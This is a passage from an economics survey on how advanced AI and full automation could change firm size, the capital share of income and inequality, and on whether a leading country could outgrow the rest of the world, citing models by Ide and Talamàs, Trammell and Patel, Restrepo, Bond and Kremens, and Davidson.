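Coordination has to raise the return to effort by more than 30% if *α* is 0.1, and by more than 150% if *α* is 0.5.

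This holds only if headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge, which it can't in Hayek's case. Owning the second café then adds nothing to a deal with the first manager, because the second café is worthless without its own manager's knowledge. Local ownership is therefore always better in that case. But AI can turn some of this knowledge into data and model weights, which headquarters can own.

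AI also lets headquarters deal with more information at once. With *N* branches, of which headquarters can follow only *K*, and managers who are all alike, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 branches and an *α* of 0.2, coordination would need to multiply the return to effort by about 12 if headquarters can follow ten branches, but only by about 1.2 if it can follow all 100.

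Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms on average, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The model most directly supports the prediction about local managers. It has only one headquarters, so it cannot show whether one centrally run chain would drive out others. It may also understate the incentive to centralise a company of AI copies, since an AI manager might make an effort without owning its café.

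Most of the early evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The share of spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. In the private sector as a whole, the four-firm share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Companies that invest heavily in information technology have also grown larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

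These examples show that computers can move decisions to head office, and that a chain can reproduce the parts of a business it can write down. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of the changes came before today's models and coincided with other changes, such as private equity firms buying and combining small businesses. Retail sales are also unusually easy to record, yet even after several decades of centralising technology, the four largest firms together have less than half the market by this measure.

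Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several conditions that would still favour local decisions. Some knowledge may be hard to record, such as what an experienced person reads in a customer's face, and models trained on past data may fail in rare cases. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars has to act on its own. Even in an economy run by machines, events would occur that no contract covered, and the agent on the spot might need authority to respond. Governments can block mergers, restrict the pooling of data or require a human decision, and people may simply want a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, although local decisions may work better during turbulent periods.

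### Renting expertise from outside

AI can also transfer knowledge from headquarters to the branches. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that if this becomes easy, local ownership may start to work where it previously couldn't. Coase had already imagined a system in which businesses bought all advice and knowledge as they needed it. A two-person company cannot employ a patent lawyer, a tax accountant and a logistics manager, but it could pay an AI developer for an hour of each kind of work. Zeytoon-Nejad likewise expects some firms to grow through economies of scale while others become smaller and more flexible, because AI reduces the cost of coordination for both.

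New companies have no old routines to replace, which may help them use AI faster than incumbents. Large companies may have better access to compute and closer relationships with AI developers. Chatterji and colleagues leave open which matters more. They also point out that any business one founder can build with AI workers, others can build too. Small entrants might therefore limit a large company's profits without making much money themselves.

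Even when expertise is cheap, firms still have some reasons to bring work in-house. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* gives the example of merchants in early industrial England, who supplied wool to weavers in their cottages and paid by the piece. Factories replaced this system partly because a merchant could set a price per yard but could not write a contract for judging fibre or training a new worker. AI may help people write fuller contracts when both sides have the same information, but it helps much less when one side is hiding something, and greater intelligence does not automatically create trust. Serôdio thinks AI will probably push work into firms on balance, even if the average firm gets smaller.

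Serôdio's argument is mainly about human employees, who know more about their own effort than their employer does. AI copies could change this and favour large firms. An owner can test its own copies and read their records, but it usually cannot do the same with a supplier's. If hidden information becomes less of a problem within companies than between them, buying the supplier becomes more attractive.

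### How firm size depends on the AI

Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, built a model in which AI can make firms smaller or larger. Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is also the fraction of problems that person can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who pass the problems they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support

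*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers with knowledge *z*. If *h* is one half, a solver can support four workers who each solve half their problems, or ten who each solve 80%.

AI turns compute into agents that all have the same knowledge, and every firm can rent them on equal terms. Basic AI, which knows about as much as a worker did before AI, makes routine work cheap, so the best human workers become solvers, who provide expert help, and the largest and smallest firms by output both shrink. Advanced AI, which knows as much as a solver did, makes expert help cheap. Some human solvers then return to routine work, and the largest and smallest firms both grow. These results apply to firms that have a solver and workers.

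Ide and Talamàs worked through examples that assume 100 million people, knowledge spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an *h* of one half. Before AI, there are 23.6 million firms, and by their formula the largest team has about eight workers. Basic AI with a *z* of 0.425 cuts the largest team to three or four workers and raises the number of firms to 46.7 million. Advanced AI with a *z* of 0.85 raises the largest team to about 13, but there are 29.3 million firms, which is still more than before AI. If the AI is advanced enough, the largest firms consist of one human solver and a team of AI workers, so they have large sales and almost no employees.

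Autonomy also matters. In a later version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2025) compare agents that can carry out projects with agents that can only give advice. If AI can only advise, no firm can have a human solver supervise AI workers, so the firms with large sales and almost no staff never appear. Total output is also lower.

The model cannot produce a single giant firm, because it allows only one solver per team and assumes perfect competition. It shows that firms can grow larger without becoming fewer. It also separates the market for AI models from the market for everything else. If competing AI models need similar amounts of compute, every firm rents the best one, so a single AI model can dominate while millions of firms use it.

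### Observations that would separate the two views

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing whether companies that adopt AI move decisions to the centre, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated. Concentration is hard to interpret by itself, since it was rising in the United States long before companies had capable AI agents. The number of employees would be a worse measure, because a company with five people and 10,000 agents would look tiny.

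Coase's definition, under which a firm grows when it starts to do for itself what it used to buy, suggests a more direct measure, the share of revenue that companies spend on outside suppliers. If AI mainly makes management cheaper, that share should fall among companies that adopt it. If AI mainly makes using markets cheaper, the share should rise, and small new companies should win more of total sales. Researchers would have to count payments for AI separately. Otherwise, a company that replaced its staff with a rented model would seem to be outsourcing.

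Researchers could also compare industries where every company rents the same models with industries where the leader has data that nobody else can get. If large companies pull ahead only where they have such data, their lead probably doesn't come from copying labour.

To absorb the rest, one company would have to succeed in many unrelated businesses. Coase expected that to be difficult because dissimilar activities are harder to organise together, whereas Patel's copied managers should find it fairly easy. If automated companies entered unrelated industries and soon matched the specialists there, that would be strong evidence for Patel's picture. If they did well only where they already had data and customers, the likelier result would be a few large companies in each industry.

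## Economic models: who earns the income when machines can do the work?

In Ide and Talamàs's model, millions of firms stay in business, but that leaves open who owns them. Economists usually start by dividing all income into wages and the capital share, which is the fraction that goes to owners of capital. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20% to 40%. If AI pushed it towards 100%, people who live on wages would get almost none of the total income.

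### Why more capital can earn less

The capital share depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages rise 10% relative to the cost of equipment. In an example from Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so the elasticity is 2. If they used only 5% more, it would be 0.5.

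Extra capital normally lowers the return on each unit. If the elasticity is below 1, the return falls so fast that owners as a group receive a smaller share of income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Patel and the economist Philip Trammell compare these owners to the owners of oases in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before. If the elasticity is above 1, extra capital remains useful enough that the owners' share grows.

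A standard formula for output shows how large the difference can be:

*Y* = [*aK*^r + (1 − *a*)*L*^r]^(1/*r*)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour and *a* sets the weight of capital. The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). If each unit of an input earns what the last unit adds to output, the capital share is *aK*^r divided by the sum in square brackets. If *a* is 0.4 and there is one unit of each input, output is 1 and capital earns 40% of it. Suppose capital then grows 100-fold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the capital share falls to 0.004/0.604, or 0.7%. With an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5 and the share rises to 4/4.6, or 87%.

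| | Output | Total wages | Capital income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 40% |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.64 | 0.01 | 0.7% |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 1 | 6.31 | 3.79 | 2.52 | 40% |
| 100 times the capital, elasticity 2 | 21.16 | 2.76 | 18.40 | 87% |

With the low elasticity, owners earn less than a thirtieth of what they did before, despite having a hundred times as much capital. With the high one, wages more than quadruple, even though workers' share of income falls from 60% to 13%.

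### What full automation would change

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, until a war or some other shock resets it, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. His argument requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be above 1. Otherwise, the faster the rich accumulate capital, the more its returns fall and everyone else's wages rise. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because this condition did not hold, but that he will probably be right about the future.

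Most of the evidence suggests that labour and capital have been complements (an elasticity below 1). A 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which Trammell and Patel cite, gathered 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, and the result was very robust for the United States. Among countries at the technological frontier, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour. If machines could already replace people, inventors would have concentrated on improving the machines instead. In a world with 100 workers and 1,000 equivalent robots, for example, improving the robots by 1% would be worth ten times as much as improving the workers by 1%.

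Steady growth also suggests that capital cannot yet expand production without more labour. If it could, each new technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but frontier economies have grown fairly steadily for centuries. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from Britain and France, where capital's share of income dipped in the middle of the 20th century even though capital was scarce relative to output. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and that the pattern may disappear once one excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation.

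Full automation would reverse all this, because robots could build and run other robots without human labour. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that capital is abundant and every product has a machine-made version that buyers regard as a close substitute, so some jobs could remain. But if AI made most work vastly more productive while some essential jobs still needed people, those jobs would become the bottleneck, and labour's share might even rise.

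No product is fully automated yet. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that capital accounts for only about half the value of American computers and electronics once one counts the work done throughout the supply chain.

### Wages tied to the price of compute

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what people would earn after full automation. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council for Anthropic. The paper assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. It divides work into two kinds. Without more "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, the economy can keep growing only if the price of that work rises without limit. The economy can keep growing without more "supplementary" work, which might include hospitality or crafts.

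AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. A person's wage then equals the value of the compute they save. Suppose an hour of an engineer's work would take $30 worth of compute. Nobody would pay the engineer more than $30, and competition would keep the wage from falling much lower, because hiring the engineer frees $30 worth of compute for something else. People in supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate their work, so nobody automates it. This is close to Hanson's result for emulated lawyers, whose wages fell to roughly the rent on their hardware, but here it applies to people, who don't need hardware.

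Wages stop growing once they reach this limit, while output grows with the supply of compute, so labour's share of income tends to zero. By Restrepo's rough figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. At the low figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of the machines. If computing capacity doubled every year, it would catch up in a little over 16 years, and five years later labour's share could be at most about 3%. This assumes that replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs. If it takes fewer, the share falls sooner.

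Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers would have to pay them at least that much. But this applies to workers as a whole, and people with particular skills could lose badly, especially if a sudden advance automates the last task that only they could do. The result also depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

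### Could capital's share reach 100%?

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the capital share, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but thinks reaching 100% requires much stronger assumptions. Investors stop adding capital when the return is too low to both cover depreciation and pay them for waiting. AI chips might lose 30% of their value each year, mainly because better ones come out. If savers also want a 3% return, every extra machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines there already are.

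The earlier formula shows that an elasticity above 1 is not enough to push labour's share to zero. Suppose that one unit of capital is worth a year's output at the start. With an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital begins at 40% and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates, but never goes below it. If investors need a 33% return, they stop adding capital at about two units, and the capital share settles at 48%. If they need 18%, they stop at 144 units and the share settles at 89%. They keep adding capital forever only if they will accept 16% or less.

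Albrecht's 33% probably exaggerates the obstacle. Old chips lose value largely because new ones do more work for the same money, so the fall in price that hurts their owner also lets the next investor buy more compute. The amount of work machines can do may keep growing even if spending on them does not. Restrepo's model can't settle the disagreement, because it assumes that compute grows without limit and leaves out whether investors would pay for it.

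Bond and Kremens (2024), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, ask instead how fast automation has to be. In their model, a fraction *θ* of the tasks that still need people becomes automatable each year. Capital's share tends to 100% if

*θ* > (1 − *σ*)(*A* − *δ* − *ρ*),

where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, *A* is the output of a unit of capital once everything is automated, *δ* is depreciation and *ρ* is the return that savers need for waiting. The right-hand side reflects how quickly capital can accumulate. Perhaps surprisingly, faster accumulation protects workers, because extra machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Automation has to outrun this effect before capital takes over.

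Using data for 1970 to 2019 and an elasticity of about 0.5, Bond and Kremens put *θ* at 0.9% a year. They put the second bracket at 4.79% or more, which makes the threshold at least 2.4%. Automation would have had to be more than two and a half times as fast to reach it. This is good evidence that ordinary automation was not about to eliminate labour's share, but much weaker evidence about the years after 2026, because *θ* is the number that capable AI agents would change most.

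### From many owners to one

Capital's share of income could reach 100% whether few or many people owned the capital. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person in a large population has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75.

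But people own different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, usually a home, and a cheap house is of little use for making robots. Company shares are far more concentrated. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorest half own 1%, which implies a Gini coefficient for share ownership well over 0.9. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might level off at around 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

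The Gini coefficient for income would level off at 0.95 if everyone paid the same tax rate, avoided sudden losses, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, because all fortunes would then grow at the same rate. This would be extraordinary inequality, but still a long way from a single owner. A Gini coefficient of 0.95 would result, for example, if 5% of the population, or about 17 million people in the United States, divided all the income equally and everyone else got nothing.

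The gap will keep widening only if some people continue to save more or earn more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one saves 80% of its income and the other saves half. After 50 years, the first is about four times as rich. When labour was scarce, the extra saving would have slowed this divergence by lowering returns and raising wages, but under full automation that no longer happens.

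Richer investors could also earn higher returns. Piketty found that from 1980 to 2010 the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, apparently because they could hire better managers and choose from more investments. Trammell and Patel expect private companies to widen this difference. Young firms often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% recently, and their value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders can't assess and the firms don't want to reveal. If a few people held nearly all the money, firms would also have less reason to go public to raise money from everyone else. But AI might make such firms easier to value, or make it cheaper to pool small savings.

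*Uneven Growth* identifies another route, in which automation itself raises the return on wealth and also makes stagnant wages more likely. In Bond and Kremens's model, workers earn lower returns than full-time owners of capital because financial frictions make them worse at investing. Bond and Kremens cite estimates of 1 to 3 percentage points a year for this gap. Once capital dominates, workers in the model also invest, but their consumption grows more slowly than owners' consumption. With Bond and Kremens's estimate of about 0.5 for how readily people trade leisure for consumption, the difference in growth is 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year, so the ratio of owners' consumption to workers' doubles roughly every 50 to 140 years.

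That gap separates owners from workers, whereas a single winner would have to outgrow the other owners. If someone with 0.2% of all wealth saved at the same rate as everyone else but earned one percentage point more a year, their fortune would take more than 600 years to reach half of the total. With a three-point advantage, it would take a little over 200 years. A much bigger advantage would shorten this a lot, but it would need a source, and fixed costs are not a promising one. If the best investment advice costs $1 million a year, that is 10% of a $10 million fund but only 0.1% of a $1 billion fund, so a fund that is already large gains very little from growing further.

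Trammell and Patel also discuss the Kelly rule, a formula for how much risk to take to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. If everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who invest approximately this way will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. But they could be a large group, and if they all choose the same investments, their shares relative to one another do not change.

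Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) make a stronger claim in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They expect larger pools of capital to earn disproportionately more if AI lets everyone extract whatever is useful from public information. Today, a small investor can sometimes beat a large one by noticing something in that information that others have missed. AI would remove this advantage, and the remaining barrier would be having the money to act. This would encourage investors to combine their money and hand decisions to a few people or AI agents. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme outcome, in which one or a few actors control nearly everything, a "capital singularity".

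They offer no model or measurements for this, and taking away a small investor's advantage does not give the large investor one. If both know the same things, a fund with $1 million can buy the same shares as a fund with $1 billion and earn the same percentage return. The large fund has an advantage only on projects with a high minimum cost, such as a chip factory, and only if small investors cannot pool their money. If they do pool it, as members of a pension fund do, control becomes concentrated while ownership stays spread out. Whoever runs the pool may gain great power over what the economy produces, which could still be dangerous, but one person would not receive all the income.

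### How gains could reach people who own little

Owners of a technology rarely keep everything it produces. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth the railways made possible went to people buying and selling the goods that trains carried, rather than to railway engineers or owners. Competition would push the price of automated goods towards the cost of producing them, as it did for the emulated lawyers' work. A family whose income stayed the same could then buy more, though a monopolist could keep much of that gain.

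Falling prices could even reduce the capital share. The world makes far more transistors than it did decades ago, but Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell's "pessimistic framing" of Moore's law is that the value of computation halves every 18 months. If people similarly lost interest in extra machine-made goods faster than machines could produce them, most spending would eventually go to whatever stayed scarce.

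Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, thinks human involvement may be one such thing. This includes any service people value more because a person is part of it, such as a medical visit in which software does all the paperwork but a doctor delivers the diagnosis. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid real money for an art print, and they valued a unique print much more highly if a person had made it than if an AI had. When Imas's team told bidders there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas takes this as a sign that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. One experiment with art prints cannot show how much people would pay for human accountants or nurses, and Imas says economists don't have those data.

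Trammell expects new products to keep the capital share high. As automation spread, people found many new things to buy, and singers' share of spending remained negligible. A Mongolian economist in the distant past might instead have predicted that automation would give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Computing may already be moving in the direction Trammell expects. Patel says that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips have arrived.

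Saving could also limit how much money reaches human services. Someone who wants to explore the galaxy never runs out of uses for machines, so they keep saving and eventually own more than someone content with a good therapist. Imas replies that if most people have enough machine-made goods, returns on capital will fall and the rich will have less reason to invest. This seems right as long as most wealth belongs to people who want to consume it, but lower returns would not restrain an owner who values accumulation for its own sake.

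Poor countries may have the hardest time getting a share of the income. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if labour no longer matters much, income per person in each country will stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Natural resources would help some countries, but they earn only around 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

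### Taxes and transfers

If markets do not spread the income widely enough, governments could tax capital and distribute the revenue. Trammell and Patel consider a global, progressive tax on capital essentially the only way to stop both wealth and pre-tax income from becoming extremely unequal. Owners would try to avoid a national tax by investing elsewhere, which is easier when growth is fast. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax. If returns are 5% a year and the investor puts them all into the other country, the investor will have twice as much capital there as in the first after about a decade. If returns are 100%, this takes less than a year. A country that attracted enough capital might also outgrow those trying to make it cooperate on the tax.

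Albrecht argues that even a worldwide tax would hurt workers, because savers can respond by spending their money instead of investing it. Less capital gets built until its pre-tax return rises enough to offset the tax, and with less capital per worker, wages fall. This objection is serious while most people live on wages. It is much weaker if wages are a tiny part of income, because workers who receive the tax revenue can gain more from it than they lose in pay.

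Bond and Kremens's model shows how much growth a government would give up to guarantee workers 20% of national income in a fully automated economy. At the lowest productivity of capital that fits their data, growth without any policy would be 2.4% a year. A tax on capital that paid for the guarantee would cut growth to 1.3%, while slowing automation enough to preserve the same share through wages would cut it to 0.4%.

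Other taxes avoid some of the damage. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy that runs on capital, though it would not stop wealth from concentrating. Landlords can't avoid a tax on land by moving it abroad, but a tax on natural resources cannot raise more than the resources earn. Vincent and colleagues would rather change who gets paid in the first place by letting writers, researchers and other producers of information bargain together over its use in AI. For this to work, competition authorities would have to permit the bargaining, and producers would have to stop AI companies from getting the same information for free.

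After raising the money, a society must still choose what to give people. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) arrange the main proposals by how much control each gives individuals over the capital itself.

| Proposal | What people receive | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of the machines | Owners who keep making such gifts a condition of cooperating with one another |
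| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | A government that keeps paying, and can keep taxing firms that do business in its territory |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The benefit of shares that the state owns | A state that answers to its citizens, votes its shares in their interest and passes on the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | Enforceable shareholder rights, a good choice of assets and perhaps limits on selling them |
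| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Equipment that they own and can shut down | Switches that other owners cannot disable and attackers cannot trigger |

Nobody seriously proposes to rely on philanthropy, and Trammell and Ho include the kill switches mainly to show what very direct control would look like. They also mention universal basic services, in which the state provides food, housing and other necessities. This requires an even more dependable government than cash does, because people could not choose what to buy.

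The usual worry about basic income is that a government might stop paying people once it no longer needs their work, since they could no longer strike. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already make large transfers to the elderly and disabled, so dependence on the state does not have to end badly. Shares offer more protection than a basic income because their owners still receive dividends if the company moves abroad. People could buy shares with their basic income, but some would save too little, and the state might want capital to be widely held for the same reason it wants votes to be.

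Universal basic capital also takes time to pay off, so Imas expects governments would combine it with something quicker, such as a negative income tax. That would top up low incomes as soon as it became law. Someone also has to choose which shares to include. Patel asked what would happen if Anthropic became worthless and an obscure robotics company took over the industry. An index fund of all public companies would spread that risk, but it would miss most of the private firms where Trammell and Patel expect the fastest growth.

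## Growth models: could a leading country outgrow the world?

The richest investors pull further ahead only if they keep saving or earning more than everyone else. Some models of economic growth suggest that a country might not need this kind of advantage, because its size alone would make it grow faster. In Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could grow this way until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the essay speculative and leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop this.

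### How a lead can widen by itself

American output is about eight times British output. If both economies grow exponentially at the same constant rate, such as 3% a year, the ratio will stay at eight to one however long the growth lasts. In superexponential growth, the rate rises over time. If it rises because the economy is getting bigger, the bigger of two economies always grows faster, and the ratio between them widens.

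Rich economies have not behaved like this in modern times, partly because they can't use their output to make more workers. AI and robots that could do all mental and physical work would remove this limit. More output would buy more labour, which would in turn produce more output.

Davidson illustrates the result with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows it grows at the rate *kY*, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.01, *t* is in years, and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1.

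| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 4% | 1.3% | 75% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 1.7% | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 2% | 98% |

By year 49, the follower is almost as large as the leader was at the start, while the leader has grown 50-fold. In year 50, the formula makes the leader's output infinite. Real output can't be infinite, so the formula can apply only before physical limits slow growth.

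Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, considers similar equations for AI systems that help to build their successors. He accepts that the equations eventually break down, since a formula that fits only briefly may still cover an enormous range of sizes. But he shows that growth towards infinity is harder to get than they suggest. Each round of the feedback loop takes time, such as the months needed to train a new model, and growth can run to infinity only if that time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Ord thinks it will probably reach a minimum instead. Progress would then speed up from its human pace, settle into a very fast exponential, and flatten out as it neared a ceiling.

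If national economies went through the same phases, the leader's advantage would rise and then disappear. Suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind the leader on the same path. At 3% annual growth, the leader's economy is about 1.5% larger. If output doubles every month, the leader's economy is six doublings ahead, or 64 times larger. The ratio stays at 64 while growth continues at that pace, and falls back to 1 when both reach the ceiling. Davidson makes a similar calculation with a longer lead. A country with an economy 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rates. If output comes to double every two years, a 14-year lead makes its economy 128 times larger. The leader's maximum size advantage therefore depends on how many years it is ahead, relative to the shortest doubling time the economy ever reaches.

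### Would growth speed up at all?

Most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth much. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviewed the arguments about whether AI could raise world growth above 30% a year, roughly ten times the current rate. At 30%, output would double in less than three years and increase about 700-fold in 25.

Their argument for this assumes that money can buy labour. A country that doubled its factories, machines and workers could then run a second copy of everything it already had, and so produce about twice as much. It could also do more research, and everybody can use a new idea at once. Drawing on published estimates of how quickly new ideas get harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that this adds 0.32 to the exponent, so doubling the inputs would eventually multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. Growth accelerates whenever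 this number is above 2, which leaves some room for error. Even if doubling the physical inputs alone raised output only 1.6-fold, the new ideas would bring the total to about 2.

They also consider an economy with no new ideas. If the computing hardware for one AI worker costs $15,000, growth exceeds 30% a year once the economy saves about a fifth of its income. If the human brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, the hardware costs $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But without new ideas, even fast growth would be exponential, and countries that all grew at 30% a year would keep their relative sizes. Explosive growth could therefore happen without any country outgrowing the others. Davidson's argument depends on the growth that comes from new ideas, which are also the easiest thing for a rival to copy.

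Erdil and Besiroglu judged nine objections to explosive growth separately:

| Objection | Their main reply | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The restrictions would have to hold worldwide for decades, against huge incentives | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or machinery runs short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land nearly 100-fold | Unlikely |
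| Automation takes many decades | Automating the last few tasks brings the largest gains | Unlikely |
| AI does not reliably do what people want | People would have to keep a large share of all tasks | Unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Past errors have been small | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too hard | More AI workers could be enough without it | Very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods | Output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human | Very unlikely |
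| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | None of them let money buy labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets a limit | The limit is still very far away | Very unlikely |

Several obstacles, each unlikely, can together create a considerable risk. These obstacles overlap, so multiplying their separate chances would exaggerate that risk. Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not.

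Sceptics put more weight on bottlenecks. More self-driving cars, for example, would replace drivers but not get passengers across town any faster, and enough of them would worsen traffic. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which every task is essential, so the scarcest one limits total output. In their model, fitted to American data, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model's incomes become infinite, but only around 2060, when machines have taken over the last human tasks. These figures are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of when firms automated each task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also expects the large gains to arrive late, because people would first have to automate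 the vast majority of these essential tasks, or "weak links".

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, get a much earlier date from a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In it, fully automating software research, with just 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this if automation advances quickly enough. Both models allow an explosion, and much of the difference between them is how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Decades of slow automation are poor evidence about AI that can do most jobs. But research is unusually easy to automate in software, because a program can run its own experiments, so a trend there may not carry over to factories or hospitals.

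The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Growth once rose about tenfold, from perhaps 0.3% a year to 3%, which makes another tenfold rise seem less absurd. But the tenfold figure depends on a shaky estimate of ancient growth, and the increase was only about three percentage points. If growth accelerates over half a century, as in Jones and Tonetti's slower case, rivals will have decades to catch up. For a leading country to outgrow the world, growth would have to accelerate at a pace closer to the fast case.

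The kind of labour the output buys may also matter. In many growth models, enough weak AI researchers equal a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds this implausible for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. If the paper is right, a large economy with a mediocre model can't make up the difference by running more copies of it. The advantage would go to the country with the best model, which might not have the largest economy.

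### Trade and self-sufficiency

Davidson's equation treats each country as isolated from the others. If countries trade, each one's growth depends on the output of its whole trading bloc, and the larger bloc grows faster. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

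Davidson thinks the United States could reach that point through its lead in AI. He gauges how much the industrial revolution helped the country that led it by Britain's share of world output, which rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 70% of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. The comparison is loose, because much of that period came before factories and Britain still ended up with far less than half of world output. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that automating three quarters of tasks could raise output eightfold is better support for the figure. A country that did this first would jump to about 73% of world output, but would then lose the advantage as others automated too.

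An alliance could start with a majority of world output. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce just over half, though they would not have a majority without Japan. Such a small lead grows slowly at first. If a bloc with 50.5% and the rest of the world both followed his equation, the bloc would have 81% by the time the world economy was 100 times larger, and would reach 90% only after its own output had grown almost 400-fold.

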